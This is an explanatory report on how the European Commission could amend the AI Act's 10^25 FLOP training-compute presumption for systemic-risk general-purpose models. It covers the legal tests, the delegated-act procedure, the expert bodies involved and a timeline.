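# Evidence the European Commission must gather to amend the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP presumption

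## The 10^25 presumption and the power to change it

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its articles cover AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and set duties according to how risky the use is. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models. These are the large models that power products like ChatGPT and that other firms build into their own systems. All providers of such models must document them. Providers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", must also test them, manage their risks and report to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

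The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. This threshold mostly determines which models are in the class. The EU's legislators agreed on it in December 2023, expected it to become outdated, and made the Commission responsible for keeping it current. As of December 2026, it is still 10^25.

### What the number counts

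A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent. Training a model consists almost entirely of such steps. The software repeatedly runs text through the model, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce that error. The total number of operations in this process is the training compute, which the Act calls the "cumulative amount of computation". Engineers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second, which is a measure of speed rather than the total the Act counts.

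10^25 is ten trillion trillion. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 317 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need twelve days at peak rate, but in practice closer to a month, because real training runs reach only part of the peak. The model usually compared with the threshold is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. When the EU agreed on the threshold that December, Verdict reported that experts said GPT-4 was the only system above it. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so this first application of the rule rested on outside estimates.

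### Article 51, paragraph by paragraph

The class rests on three definitions in Article 3. A general-purpose AI model, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before they reach the market. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. It must be able to spread at scale along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

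These definitions are relative. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. A model that was among the most advanced in 2023 may not be in 2026, even though its training compute is the same. The last paragraph of Article 51 is meant to solve the problem of a fixed threshold for a changing group of models.

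Under paragraph 1, a model can enter the class in two ways. Under point (a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the assessor must judge with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The paragraph doesn't specify a test or a score. Under point (b), the Commission can designate a single model by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission assesses this using the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples.

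Under paragraph 2, a model whose training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed" to have the high-impact capabilities of point (a). Compute serves as a proxy for capabilities, which are much harder to measure. The presumption is not conclusive, because Article 52 lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

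The threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission must act first. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes a provider's duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of expecting to meet it, since developers allocate compute for large training runs well in advance. If a model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to find it, gather the facts and justify a decision. Raising the threshold above 10^25 would therefore shift the work of showing that the models between the old and new thresholds are dangerous from the provider to the Commission, without declaring those models harmless.

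Under paragraph 3 in the consolidated text, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this in light of technological developments, such as algorithmic improvements or greater hardware efficiency.

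The word "shall" in that sentence imposes a duty on the Commission, but only "when necessary", and the Commission is the first to judge necessity. The sentence refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but only paragraph 2 contains a figure, so it is unclear what amending a threshold in paragraph 1 would mean. The Commission could change the number without supplementing the benchmarks and indicators, or supplement them without changing the number. It takes a fairly broad view of its options, writing in its 2024 questions and answers that it could adjust the value, introduce additional thresholds, or do both.

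The two technological developments that the paragraph names also support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more firms cross a fixed threshold with models that are far from the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The paragraph leaves the direction open and requires only that the threshold reflect the state of the art.

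Article 51(3) also sets no deadline. By contrast, a paragraph added to Article 2 in 2026 requires the Commission to adopt certain delegated acts on high-risk systems by 2 August 2027 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that where a law sets no deadline, the Commission may choose when to act and arrange its agenda accordingly.

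### What follows from classification

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, and report incidents. It must run state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

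### Where the number came from

The figure dates from the last days of the trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission agree on a common text. On 7 December 2023, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report by the news site Euractiv on a compromise document. The document already contained the automatic classification above 10^25 FLOP and a new annex with criteria for designating other models, including the number of business users and the model's parameters. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the whole Act two days later, after about 36 hours of talks. Mondaq's *EU AI Regulation*, a summary of the deal, notes that it already allowed the threshold to be updated in light of technological advances.

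The best available evidence of which models the legislators meant to catch is second-hand. *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a poor copy on techcom.pages.dev of a news report on the deal, reports the Commission's suggestion that the figure was there to capture the frontier models of the day. It also reports that the Commission maintained the legislators had not discussed whether particular models, such as GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, would be covered. An official said providers would have to assess for themselves whether they met the threshold.

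Outside observers instead named the models they expected the threshold to cover. In a statement on the day of the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) counted GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two others, and thought the threshold too high for that reason. His count differs slightly from the one in Verdict, as one would expect when only the companies had the figures, but both put the class at a handful of models at most. Any claim that the threshold has drifted from its purpose starts from that expectation, but Article 51 does not specify how many models the class should contain.

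### The instrument and the bodies around it

A delegated act is a measure the Commission uses to amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law, under a power that law gives it. Parliament and the Council can each block the act, but they do not negotiate its text as they would for a new regulation, so it is much quicker than reopening the AI Act.

Five bodies recur in any discussion of how the Commission would use this power:

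- The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as having sole authority to enforce the Act's rules on them. In law it is not a separate agency: Article 3(47) equates references to the AI Office with references to the Commission.
- The AI Board consists of one representative per member state. Its tasks, according to the European Commission, include discussing draft delegated acts.
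- The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models and, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) explains, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk.
- The Advisory Forum brings together industry, civil society and academia to advise the Commission and the Board.
- The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's own science service.

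Two of these bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, are very recent. The Commission was still recruiting for the Scientific Panel in August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It established the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act Advisory Forum*. Digital Watch's *EU AI Board reviews AI Act implementation and tech sovereignty agenda* reports that the Commission presented both bodies to the member states at an AI Board meeting that month. Neither was therefore available to advise the Commission for most of the time it was considering a new threshold.

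### The Commission's handling of the threshold

The Commission first signalled work on the question in its 2024 questions and answers, where it announced that the AI Office would clarify how it classified models and would draw on a JRC research project. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the scope of the duties for general-purpose models kept the figure of 10^25 (copy hosted by PPC Land, 2025). On 10 October 2025 the JRC published six reports on general-purpose models, which Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) summarises. The same year it also issued an external study specifically on compute thresholds.

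In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex on 30 July 2025 that the Commission would use the next AI Board meeting, on 18 September, to brief member states on its plan to update the threshold. France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to act alone, by delegated act, and to keep the change out of its wider package for simplifying EU digital law.

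That September meeting does not appear in the European Commission's list of Board meetings, which goes from 30 June 2025 straight to 24 October. The October meeting may have replaced it. ERTICO's *AI strategy and implementation of the AI Act* reproduces a Commission notice about the October meeting, which mentions an update on the first months of the rules for general-purpose models. It is unclear from the notice whether that update covered the threshold.

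A more definite plan emerged in February 2026, again through the press. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), an internal Commission document on priorities for the year included a delegated act, "tentatively scheduled for 2026", that might revise the compute threshold. The same document postponed further work on the qualitative criteria for designation and on the rules for paying the Scientific Panel. Bertuzzi, who had seen the document, also reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the designation criteria had been postponed. The Commission therefore seemed more willing to revise the threshold than to develop the alternatives to it. LexisNexis cautioned that it was unclear whether the lower-priority items could still be adopted that year.

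The tentative entry in the internal list does not commit the Commission to updating the threshold. The official summary of the next Board meeting, the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting* (2026), covers AI labelling, regulatory sandboxes and unspecified "other updates", but does not mention the threshold. Three weeks later, on 9 April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months, compared with a handful in December 2023.

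Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added two prohibitions, but left Article 51 and its 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 51 has no such mark. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them in Article 51.

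The Commission gained the power to enforce providers' duties on 2 August 2026, a week after the Omnibus took effect. The duties had applied since 2 August 2025, with two years' grace for models already on the market. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. A provider just above 10^25 FLOP now has a financial reason to care where the threshold is set, and the Commission has a larger class of models to supervise if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

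The AI Board has met twice since then, on 17 September and 18 November 2026. Press coverage up to early December 2026 contains no mention of a draft delegated act. One could still exist, because the Commission posts drafts for public feedback on its "Have your say" portal, where a technical draft can appear without being reported in the press. An adopted amendment would be harder to miss, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law's implementation last updated on 21 October 2026, lists no new threshold among its milestones.

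## What the Commission must do to adopt an amendment

Before a new threshold can take effect, the law requires the Commission to establish that the change is necessary, consult experts from the member states, state its reasons, and wait while Parliament and the Council decide whether to object. The AI Act doesn't mention public feedback on the draft or an impact assessment. Those steps come from the Commission's own "better regulation" guidelines and from the *Interinstitutional Agreement on better law-making* (Council of the European Union, 2016), which Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed on 13 April 2016. Any further step, such as commissioning a study or sending industry a questionnaire, is the Commission's choice.

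In the table below, "expected" means that the Commission has promised the step or normally takes it, but the AI Act does not require it for the amendment.

| Step | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Establish that the change is necessary to reflect the state of the art | Article 51(3) | Binding |
| Consult experts from every member state on the draft | Article 97(4) and the 2016 agreement | Binding |
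| State the reasons for the act | Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU | Binding |
| Notify Parliament and the Council and wait for the objection period to end | Article 97(5) and (6) | Binding |
| Engage with scientists, industry and civil society | Recital 111 | Expected |
| Post the draft for four weeks of public feedback | Better-regulation guidelines | Expected |
| Assess impacts, if they are likely to be significant | 2016 agreement, point 13 | Expected |
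| Run a questionnaire or a targeted consultation | Commission's choice | Optional |
| Commission a study or request an expert opinion | Commission's choice | Optional |

### The necessity test

Under Article 51(3), an amendment must be necessary for the threshold to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission therefore has to establish where the state of the art lies, why 10^25 FLOP no longer corresponds to it, and why the new figure would correspond better. The Act does not define "state of the art", but the most natural reading ties it to high-impact capabilities, for which compute is the proxy. On this reading, the Commission must show that the threshold no longer matches the group of models with those capabilities, but it does not need to show that any model has caused harm.

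The paragraph lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency only as examples, so other technological developments count too, such as a shift of computation from training models to answering questions. Regulatory cost, the concern of France and Germany, is not a technological development and does not meet the test by itself. The Commission could still give them the result they want if it documented that the capabilities of models just above 10^25 FLOP had fallen well behind the frontier.

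### Recital 111

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs in an EU law's preamble, which comes before the articles. They explain the law's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the articles, but courts and officials do use recitals to interpret unclear articles. The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a communication on how the EU makes law, likewise says that recitals should give the reasoning behind an act and explain how to interpret it.

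The grammar of Article 51(3) is ambiguous. Its phrase about technological developments could apply to amending thresholds, or only to supplementing benchmarks. Recital 111 resolves this by linking both of the article's examples of such developments directly to the threshold. It calls 10^25 an "initial threshold", to be adjusted over time for "technological and industrial changes". The word "industrial", which is absent from the article, gives the Commission some support for considering how many companies now train models of this size, as well as how they train them.

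The recital also comes closest to setting an evidence standard. Thresholds, and the tools and benchmarks for assessing capabilities, should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A threshold can fail as a predictor by including less capable models or missing highly capable ones. If thirty models exceeded 10^25 FLOP but only ten matched the most advanced models in capability tests, two thirds of the threshold's presumptions would be wrong. If five models below the threshold also matched the most advanced ones, the threshold would miss them, and raising it would not help. To judge a proposed figure by the recital's standard, the Commission would therefore need capability results for models on both sides of the old and new thresholds, not just a list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

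The Commission has to pair those results with figures for cumulative compute. According to the recital, this covers everything meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, the generation of synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Many outside estimates focus on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. If the Commission based a new threshold on such estimates but applied it to cumulative compute, more models would exceed the threshold than its analysis predicted.

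Under the recital, the AI Office should also seek input on these questions from researchers, companies, civil society groups and other specialists. The recital does not specify a format, set a minimum number of participants or require publication, so a single workshop might satisfy it. Preparing an amendment without any contact outside the Commission and the member states would be hard to reconcile with the recital, but would not by itself breach an article of the Act.

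Recital 173, which covers the delegated powers in general, stresses "appropriate consultations" during preparatory work, including with experts (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*). It also refers to "the threshold" for general-purpose models, in the singular, whereas Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in two paragraphs. The singular suggests that the legislators had only the compute figure in mind.

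### The stricter wording of Articles 6 and 7

Elsewhere in the Act, the legislators specified much more precisely what the Commission must prove. Annex III lists AI systems in sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit and policing. These systems normally count as high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets one of several conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. Under Article 6(6), the Commission may add or modify conditions where there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk of harm. Under Article 6(7), it must delete a condition where concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

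Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use of AI to the Annex III list if it falls in one of the listed fields and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already there. To compare the risks, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, how much the people affected depend on its output, and how easily someone can correct or reverse the result. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

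Article 51(3) does not contain the phrase "concrete and reliable evidence" or a list of criteria. The legislators may have left the phrase out deliberately, giving the Commission more discretion. One practical reason to think so is that companies rarely publish their training compute, so requiring such evidence could have prevented the Commission from updating the figure at all. The Commission can more easily rely on estimates, trends and expert judgement under Article 51(3) than under Article 6.

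The Commission still needs evidence to amend the threshold under Article 51(3). Necessity and the state of the art are both matters of fact, and the EU courts expect the Commission to examine the relevant facts carefully whether or not an article says so. Articles 6(6) and 51(3) differ mainly in how certain the evidence must be and what form it must take. Under Article 6(6), the Commission has to point to actual systems that pose no significant risk. Under Article 51(3), it could rely on a well-founded estimate that a class of models has changed, without proving this for each model.

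Article 51(3) also doesn't require the Commission to preserve the Act's overall level of protection, and this omission may matter more than the other. The Commission must preserve that level when it changes the Article 6 conditions or removes anything from the Annex III list. The legislators repeated the safeguard in 2026 when they created a new delegated power for high-risk systems in Article 2(13). The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu allows a limit on the Act's requirements only if it "does not reduce the overall level of protection". To raise the threshold under Article 51(3), the Commission would have to show that the state of the art had moved, but not that the public would remain equally well protected once fewer providers had the heavier duties. Opponents of an increase could still invoke the Act's general aim of a high level of protection, though that argument would be weaker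 than one based on an express condition.

### Article 97, step by step

Article 97 sets out the procedure for all the Act's delegated acts. Most of it follows the model clauses appended to the 2016 agreement, so it reflects general EU practice more than any particular view of AI.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, which includes the 2026 amendments, the Commission holds the power to amend the threshold for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on its use of the delegated powers at least nine months before the period ends, by about 1 November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, by about 1 May 2029. Expiry therefore puts little pressure on the Commission to act soon, but it will have to account in the report for a power it may not have used.

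Before it adopts an act, the Commission must consult experts designated by each member state. Article 97(4) requires this consultation to follow the principles of the 2016 agreement, which makes the agreement's rules on these experts much firmer than its other commitments. The Commission must share the draft text early enough for the experts to prepare. It can use an existing expert group or call a special meeting, but the member states choose who attends. At the end of a meeting or in the follow-up, officials must state their conclusions and how they will take the experts' views into account, and the minutes must record this. If the Commission then changes the substance of the draft, it must give the experts a chance to react to the new version.

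An oral briefing on the Commission's plans, like the one it reportedly intended to give the AI Board in September 2025, would not meet these requirements unless the experts also saw a draft. The experts do not vote, so the Commission could adopt a figure of 10^26 even if most of them opposed it, provided it had consulted them properly and explained its conclusions.

Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time as the national experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The Commission must also regularly publish indicative lists of planned delegated acts. Since December 2017, the three institutions have run a joint online register of these acts. The register is a better place than the press to look for a planned change to the threshold.

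Once the Commission adopts the act, it must notify Parliament and the Council simultaneously. They then have three months to object, a month longer than the norm in the 2016 agreement. Either of them can extend the period by another three months. Under the agreement, the period begins only when both institutions have the act in all 24 official EU languages, which can delay the start.

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so France and Germany could not block a lower threshold without at least 18 others. If the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only reject the act, which would leave the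 threshold at 10^25 unless a later act changed it.

The Commission may want to change both the threshold and, at the same time, the Annex XIII criteria for designating individual models, but the powers to do so are separate, in Articles 51(3) and 52(4). The 2016 agreement allows the Commission to combine powers in one act if it can justify a substantive link between them. An institution that objects must indicate which power its objection concerns. The link here is fairly obvious, since the criteria exist partly to catch models that the threshold misses.

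Parliament or the Council can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation takes effect the day after its publication in the Official Journal, or on a later date set in the decision. It would leave an already adopted threshold in force but prevent the Commission from changing it again.

The AI Act provides no urgency procedure for these delegated acts. Some EU laws let a delegated act apply immediately, with objections afterwards, but under the 2016 agreement the law that grants the power must provide for this. The three-month period can end early only if both institutions tell the Commission that they will not object.

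### Public feedback and impact assessment

The Commission normally leaves a draft delegated act open for comment on its feedback portal for four weeks. Its 2021 better-regulation guidelines set that period and allow exceptions; neither the AI Act nor the 2016 agreement requires it. The agreement is inconsistent about public involvement. In point 28, the Commission commits to gathering all necessary expertise before it adopts delegated acts, including "through public consultations". Under the annex on delegated acts, preparation "may also include" consultations with stakeholders. Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union also requires the Commission to consult the parties concerned broadly, but sets no format or length.

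Four weeks is enough time for a large company or a well-staffed campaign group to comment on one number, but it is short for anyone who needs to produce new evidence, such as capability tests of models near the proposed threshold. If the Commission wants data as well as opinions, it would do better to ask before it has a draft, as it has done in other fields. For example, its *Targeted consultation on limited assurance standard*, which covered checks on companies' sustainability reports, collected evidence and views while officials were still preparing the delegated act.

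An impact assessment would take much more work. In point 13 of the 2016 agreement, the Commission commits to doing one for any initiative, expressly including delegated acts, that it expects to have significant economic, environmental or social impacts. The assessment should cover the scale of the problem, alternative solutions, and their likely costs and benefits, with particular attention to smaller firms. The Commission's internal quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews it. The Commission publishes the assessment and the Board's opinion when it adopts the initiative.

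People could disagree about whether a new threshold would have significant impacts. The heavier duties fall directly on a small number of providers, most of them large, and a tenfold increase in the figure would relieve some of them of costs, which suggests a light analysis. But the class of models with systemic risk exists because the legislators considered its models capable of large-scale harm, and a provider that breaks the rules risks a heavy fine. The Commission also cannot rely on earlier work, because its impact assessment for the AI Act dates from April 2021, more than two years before the negotiators agreed on 10^25 in the trilogue. An assessment now would be the first to compare the costs and benefits of different thresholds.

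Recent practice suggests that the Commission may not prepare an impact assessment. ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law organisation, quotes a count by Parliament's research service of the 80 legislative proposals submitted since 1 December 2024. Only 18 had an impact assessment, and 25 of the other 62 had or would have a staff working document with some analysis. The count covers proposals for full laws, which usually need an assessment more than a technical delegated act does.

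### What changed in 2026

The Commission changed its approach to better regulation in its communication of 28 April 2026. It said the new approach took effect immediately and would be implemented gradually until it revised the better regulation guidelines and toolbox. It was still revising them in the summer, according to *Commission reply on Better Regulation offers little reassurance to civil society*, a press release from the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has finished. An amendment drafted now would therefore fall under the 2021 guidelines as modified by the communication.

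The binding steps for amending the threshold have not changed. The 2016 agreement still applies, and the only 2026 amendments to Article 97 add two new powers to its lists. The expected steps have become more flexible, as the Commission now aims to consult the public only once on each initiative, by a call for evidence or a questionnaire. It also aims not to count the main holiday periods towards the consultation time. It can shorten the standard twelve weeks for a questionnaire by up to six weeks when it also runs other consultations. None of the key actions in this part of the communication concerns the four-week feedback period on draft delegated acts, but the aim of consulting only once could become an argument for skipping that period after an earlier call for evidence.

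For impact assessments, the communication distinguishes major initiatives from targeted ones, which improve how existing rules work without significantly changing their objectives. Changing one number under Article 51(3) would most likely be a targeted initiative. In that case, the analysis could be shorter, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board would issue recommendations instead of a formal positive or negative opinion.

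The provisions on urgency could reduce the evidence further. The Commission will consider factors including legal deadlines, the consequences of inaction and the broad category of a "political context creating a need for urgent action". In exceptional cases it can publish its analysis up to three months after it adopts a proposal. The communication mainly covers legislative proposals, and it is unclear whether this rule extends to delegated acts. If it does, the analysis of a new threshold could appear on the day the objection period ends, too late for Parliament or the Council to use.

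Critics think the changes weaken the evidence behind EU rules generally. An article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the changes risk making consultation and evidence-gathering discretionary, although the Treaties require both. The Good Lobby's *The Commission's response to our demand* (2026) reports that more than 60 civil society organisations, trade unions and academics made a similar complaint in an open letter in June. In September the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and civil society groups, supported simpler rules but wanted stronger evidence and more democratic scrutiny, according to its *Better regulation does not mean deregulation* (2026).

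In the communication, the Commission responds to the first of these concerns by saying that it expects to produce more impact assessments because each will be narrower. That may prove right for major laws, but the communication leaves the Commission free to do either a thorough or a thin analysis of the threshold. The communication also shows how many other acts officials have to work on. The Commission deprioritised about 30% of the delegated and implementing acts it had planned for 2026, though not the review of the compute threshold.

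### A calendar

This calendar shows how long adoption would take if the Commission had a complete draft on 11 January 2027 and did no impact assessment. The law fixes the objection period, and the guidelines set the feedback period. The other intervals are fairly optimistic assumptions.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Draft goes to national experts, Parliament and the Council | 11 January 2027 |
| Meeting with national experts | 1 February |
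| Four weeks of public feedback | 8 February to 8 March |
| Revision, second expert review, internal approval and translation | 8 March to 3 May |
| Adoption, and notification in all languages | 3 May |
| End of the objection period | 3 August |
| Publication in the Official Journal | 10 August |
| Entry into force on the twentieth day after publication | 30 August |

This process takes about seven and a half months. If Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, it ends on 3 November and the new threshold enters into force around 30 November, after ten and a half months. If both institutions waive their right to object, and do so soon after notification, the Commission could finish in June. A full impact assessment would probably add six months to a year before the first step.

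Holiday breaks can delay an amendment by weeks. Under the 2016 agreement, the Commission does not send delegated acts to Parliament and the Council between 15 July and 20 August, or between 22 December and 6 January. If an act were ready on 14 July, its objection period would end in mid-October. If it were ready a day later, the period would end in late November.

The winter break also limits the time the Commission has to adopt the act in 2026, as it tentatively plans to do. If a draft were posted for feedback on 7 December 2026, the usual four weeks would end on 4 January 2027, so the Commission can allow the full period and still adopt the act this year only if feedback is already well under way. Even if Parliament and the Council received the act on 21 December, the last possible day before the break, they could normally object until 21 March 2027.

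### How far the frontier moves in the meantime

Training compute for the largest models grows by a factor of four to five a year, according to common estimates. If it grows steadily by a factor of *g* per year, compute after *m* months is *g*^(*m*/12) times its starting value.

| Waiting time | Growth at 4 times a year | Growth at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objection period (3 months) | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
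| Extended objection period (6 months) | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| First draft to entry into force (7.6 months) | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| The same with an extension (10.6 months) | 3.4 times | 4.1 times |

The largest training runs would therefore grow by 40 to 50% during the ordinary three-month objection period. If the Commission set the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model on the day of adoption, the threshold would equal about 7% of the largest model's compute by the end of that period, before it had applied to anyone. After an extended period, it would equal about 5%.

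Growth by a factor of 1.5 during the objection period would offset little of a tenfold increase in the threshold, but growth over the whole procedure would offset much more. At these rates, frontier training compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, and the calendar above takes seven and a half to ten and a half months. If the Commission chose a figure to fit the models that existed when it began drafting, roughly two fifths to three fifths of the time gained by the increase would have passed before the figure applied. Officials would do better to choose a figure for the models they expect a year or two after entry into force. The supporting evidence would then have to include a forecast of training compute and capabilities, with its margin of error, as well as a count of existing models.

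## Which expert bodies can advise the Commission

Before the Commission amends the threshold, it must consult experts chosen by the member states. The three advisory bodies that the AI Act created (the AI Board, the Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel) and the Commission's own Joint Research Centre can also advise it on the threshold, though not all of them can do so without a request. The Commission does not need an opinion from any of these four bodies before it amends the threshold.

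| Body | Members | Who can start work on the threshold | Must the Commission consult it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member-state experts | Chosen by each member state | The Commission, by sending them a draft | Yes |
| AI Board | One representative per member state | The Commission or the Board itself | No |
| Advisory Forum | 174 selected stakeholders and five permanent members | The Commission or the AI Board, by requesting an opinion | No |
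| Scientific Panel | 60 independent experts | The AI Office or the Panel's own members | No |
| Joint Research Centre | Commission scientists, who can bring in outside experts | The Commission | No |

### The AI Board and the member-state experts

Under *Article 66* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Board "may" issue recommendations and written opinions on any matter related to the Act's implementation, at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. The listed examples include "the preparation of the delegated or implementing acts", which clearly covers a new threshold. The Commission does not have to ask for an opinion or follow one.

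The same list has a separate entry for possible changes to Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, and to the Act's prohibitions, but none for Article 51(3). The omission probably makes no legal difference, since the general entry on delegated acts is broad enough to cover Article 51(3). The reason may just be that national authorities supervise most high-risk systems.

A government can send the same official to the Board and to the mandatory expert consultation. The consultation concerns a specific draft, but the Board can give its opinion much earlier, for example on whether the threshold needs to change at all.

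Each member state has one vote under the rules of procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024). The Board aims for consensus but can adopt an opinion by a simple majority of its members, 14 of 27. Since the Council needs at least 20 member states to block a delegated act, the Board could advise against a threshold that the Council could not block. If 20 or more governments supported a critical opinion, the Commission would know before adopting the act that it risked an objection.

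Under the 2024 rules, the AI Office should also add an item to the draft agenda if at least three member states give reasons for it. France and Germany, which wanted a higher threshold in 2025, therefore needed only one other member state to join them in proposing a discussion.

If the Commission held the mandatory consultation at an ordinary Board meeting, the experts might have little time to prepare, because the 2024 rules let the AI Office send documents as late as seven days before a meeting, or three in urgent cases. That is enough time to form a view on one number, but not to check the estimates behind it. One of the Board's sub-groups, the GPAI Steering Group, might be more suitable, because governments can send specialists to sub-groups instead of their usual representatives. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) mention a technical briefing for this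 sub-group on the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. At that meeting, in March 2025, several Board members asked for more consultation of member states and longer consultation periods.

The European Commission lists six documents that the Board has endorsed, none of which is about the compute threshold. One is an August 2025 assessment that the code of practice is adequate. Providers can voluntarily use the code to show they comply with the Act. The other documents concern medical devices, the labelling of AI-generated content and technical standards.

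The Board's most recent meeting, on 18 November 2026, dealt mainly with subjects other than the threshold. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the agenda included industrial uses of AI, tests of autonomous vehicles, regulatory sandboxes and market surveillance. It also included a "technological stocktaking", which could have addressed training compute, but the published summary does not mention the threshold. The full minutes might give more detail. Under the 2024 rules, the AI Office has until 18 December, 30 days after the meeting, to send them to members.

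Uuk also reports that the Board endorsed new rules of procedure, under which it will elect a chair to a two-year term, and that it expects to meet next in early March. If the Commission had a draft ready in January 2027, it would have to call a separate meeting of national experts or wait about a month for the Board to meet.

### The Advisory Forum

The Forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, among companies, small and large ones. The European Commission's *Article 67* allows the Forum to give written advice when the Board or the Commission asks for it, but doesn't expressly allow unrequested opinions. Member states could therefore obtain the Forum's views on the threshold through the Board, even if the Commission preferred not to ask.

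Articles 40 and 41 require the Commission to consult the Advisory Forum when it prepares requests for technical standards and when it drafts common specifications, the technical rules it can adopt itself if suitable standards are missing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). Article 51(3) contains no similar duty, but consulting the Forum would be an easy way to get the outside input that Recital 111 calls for.

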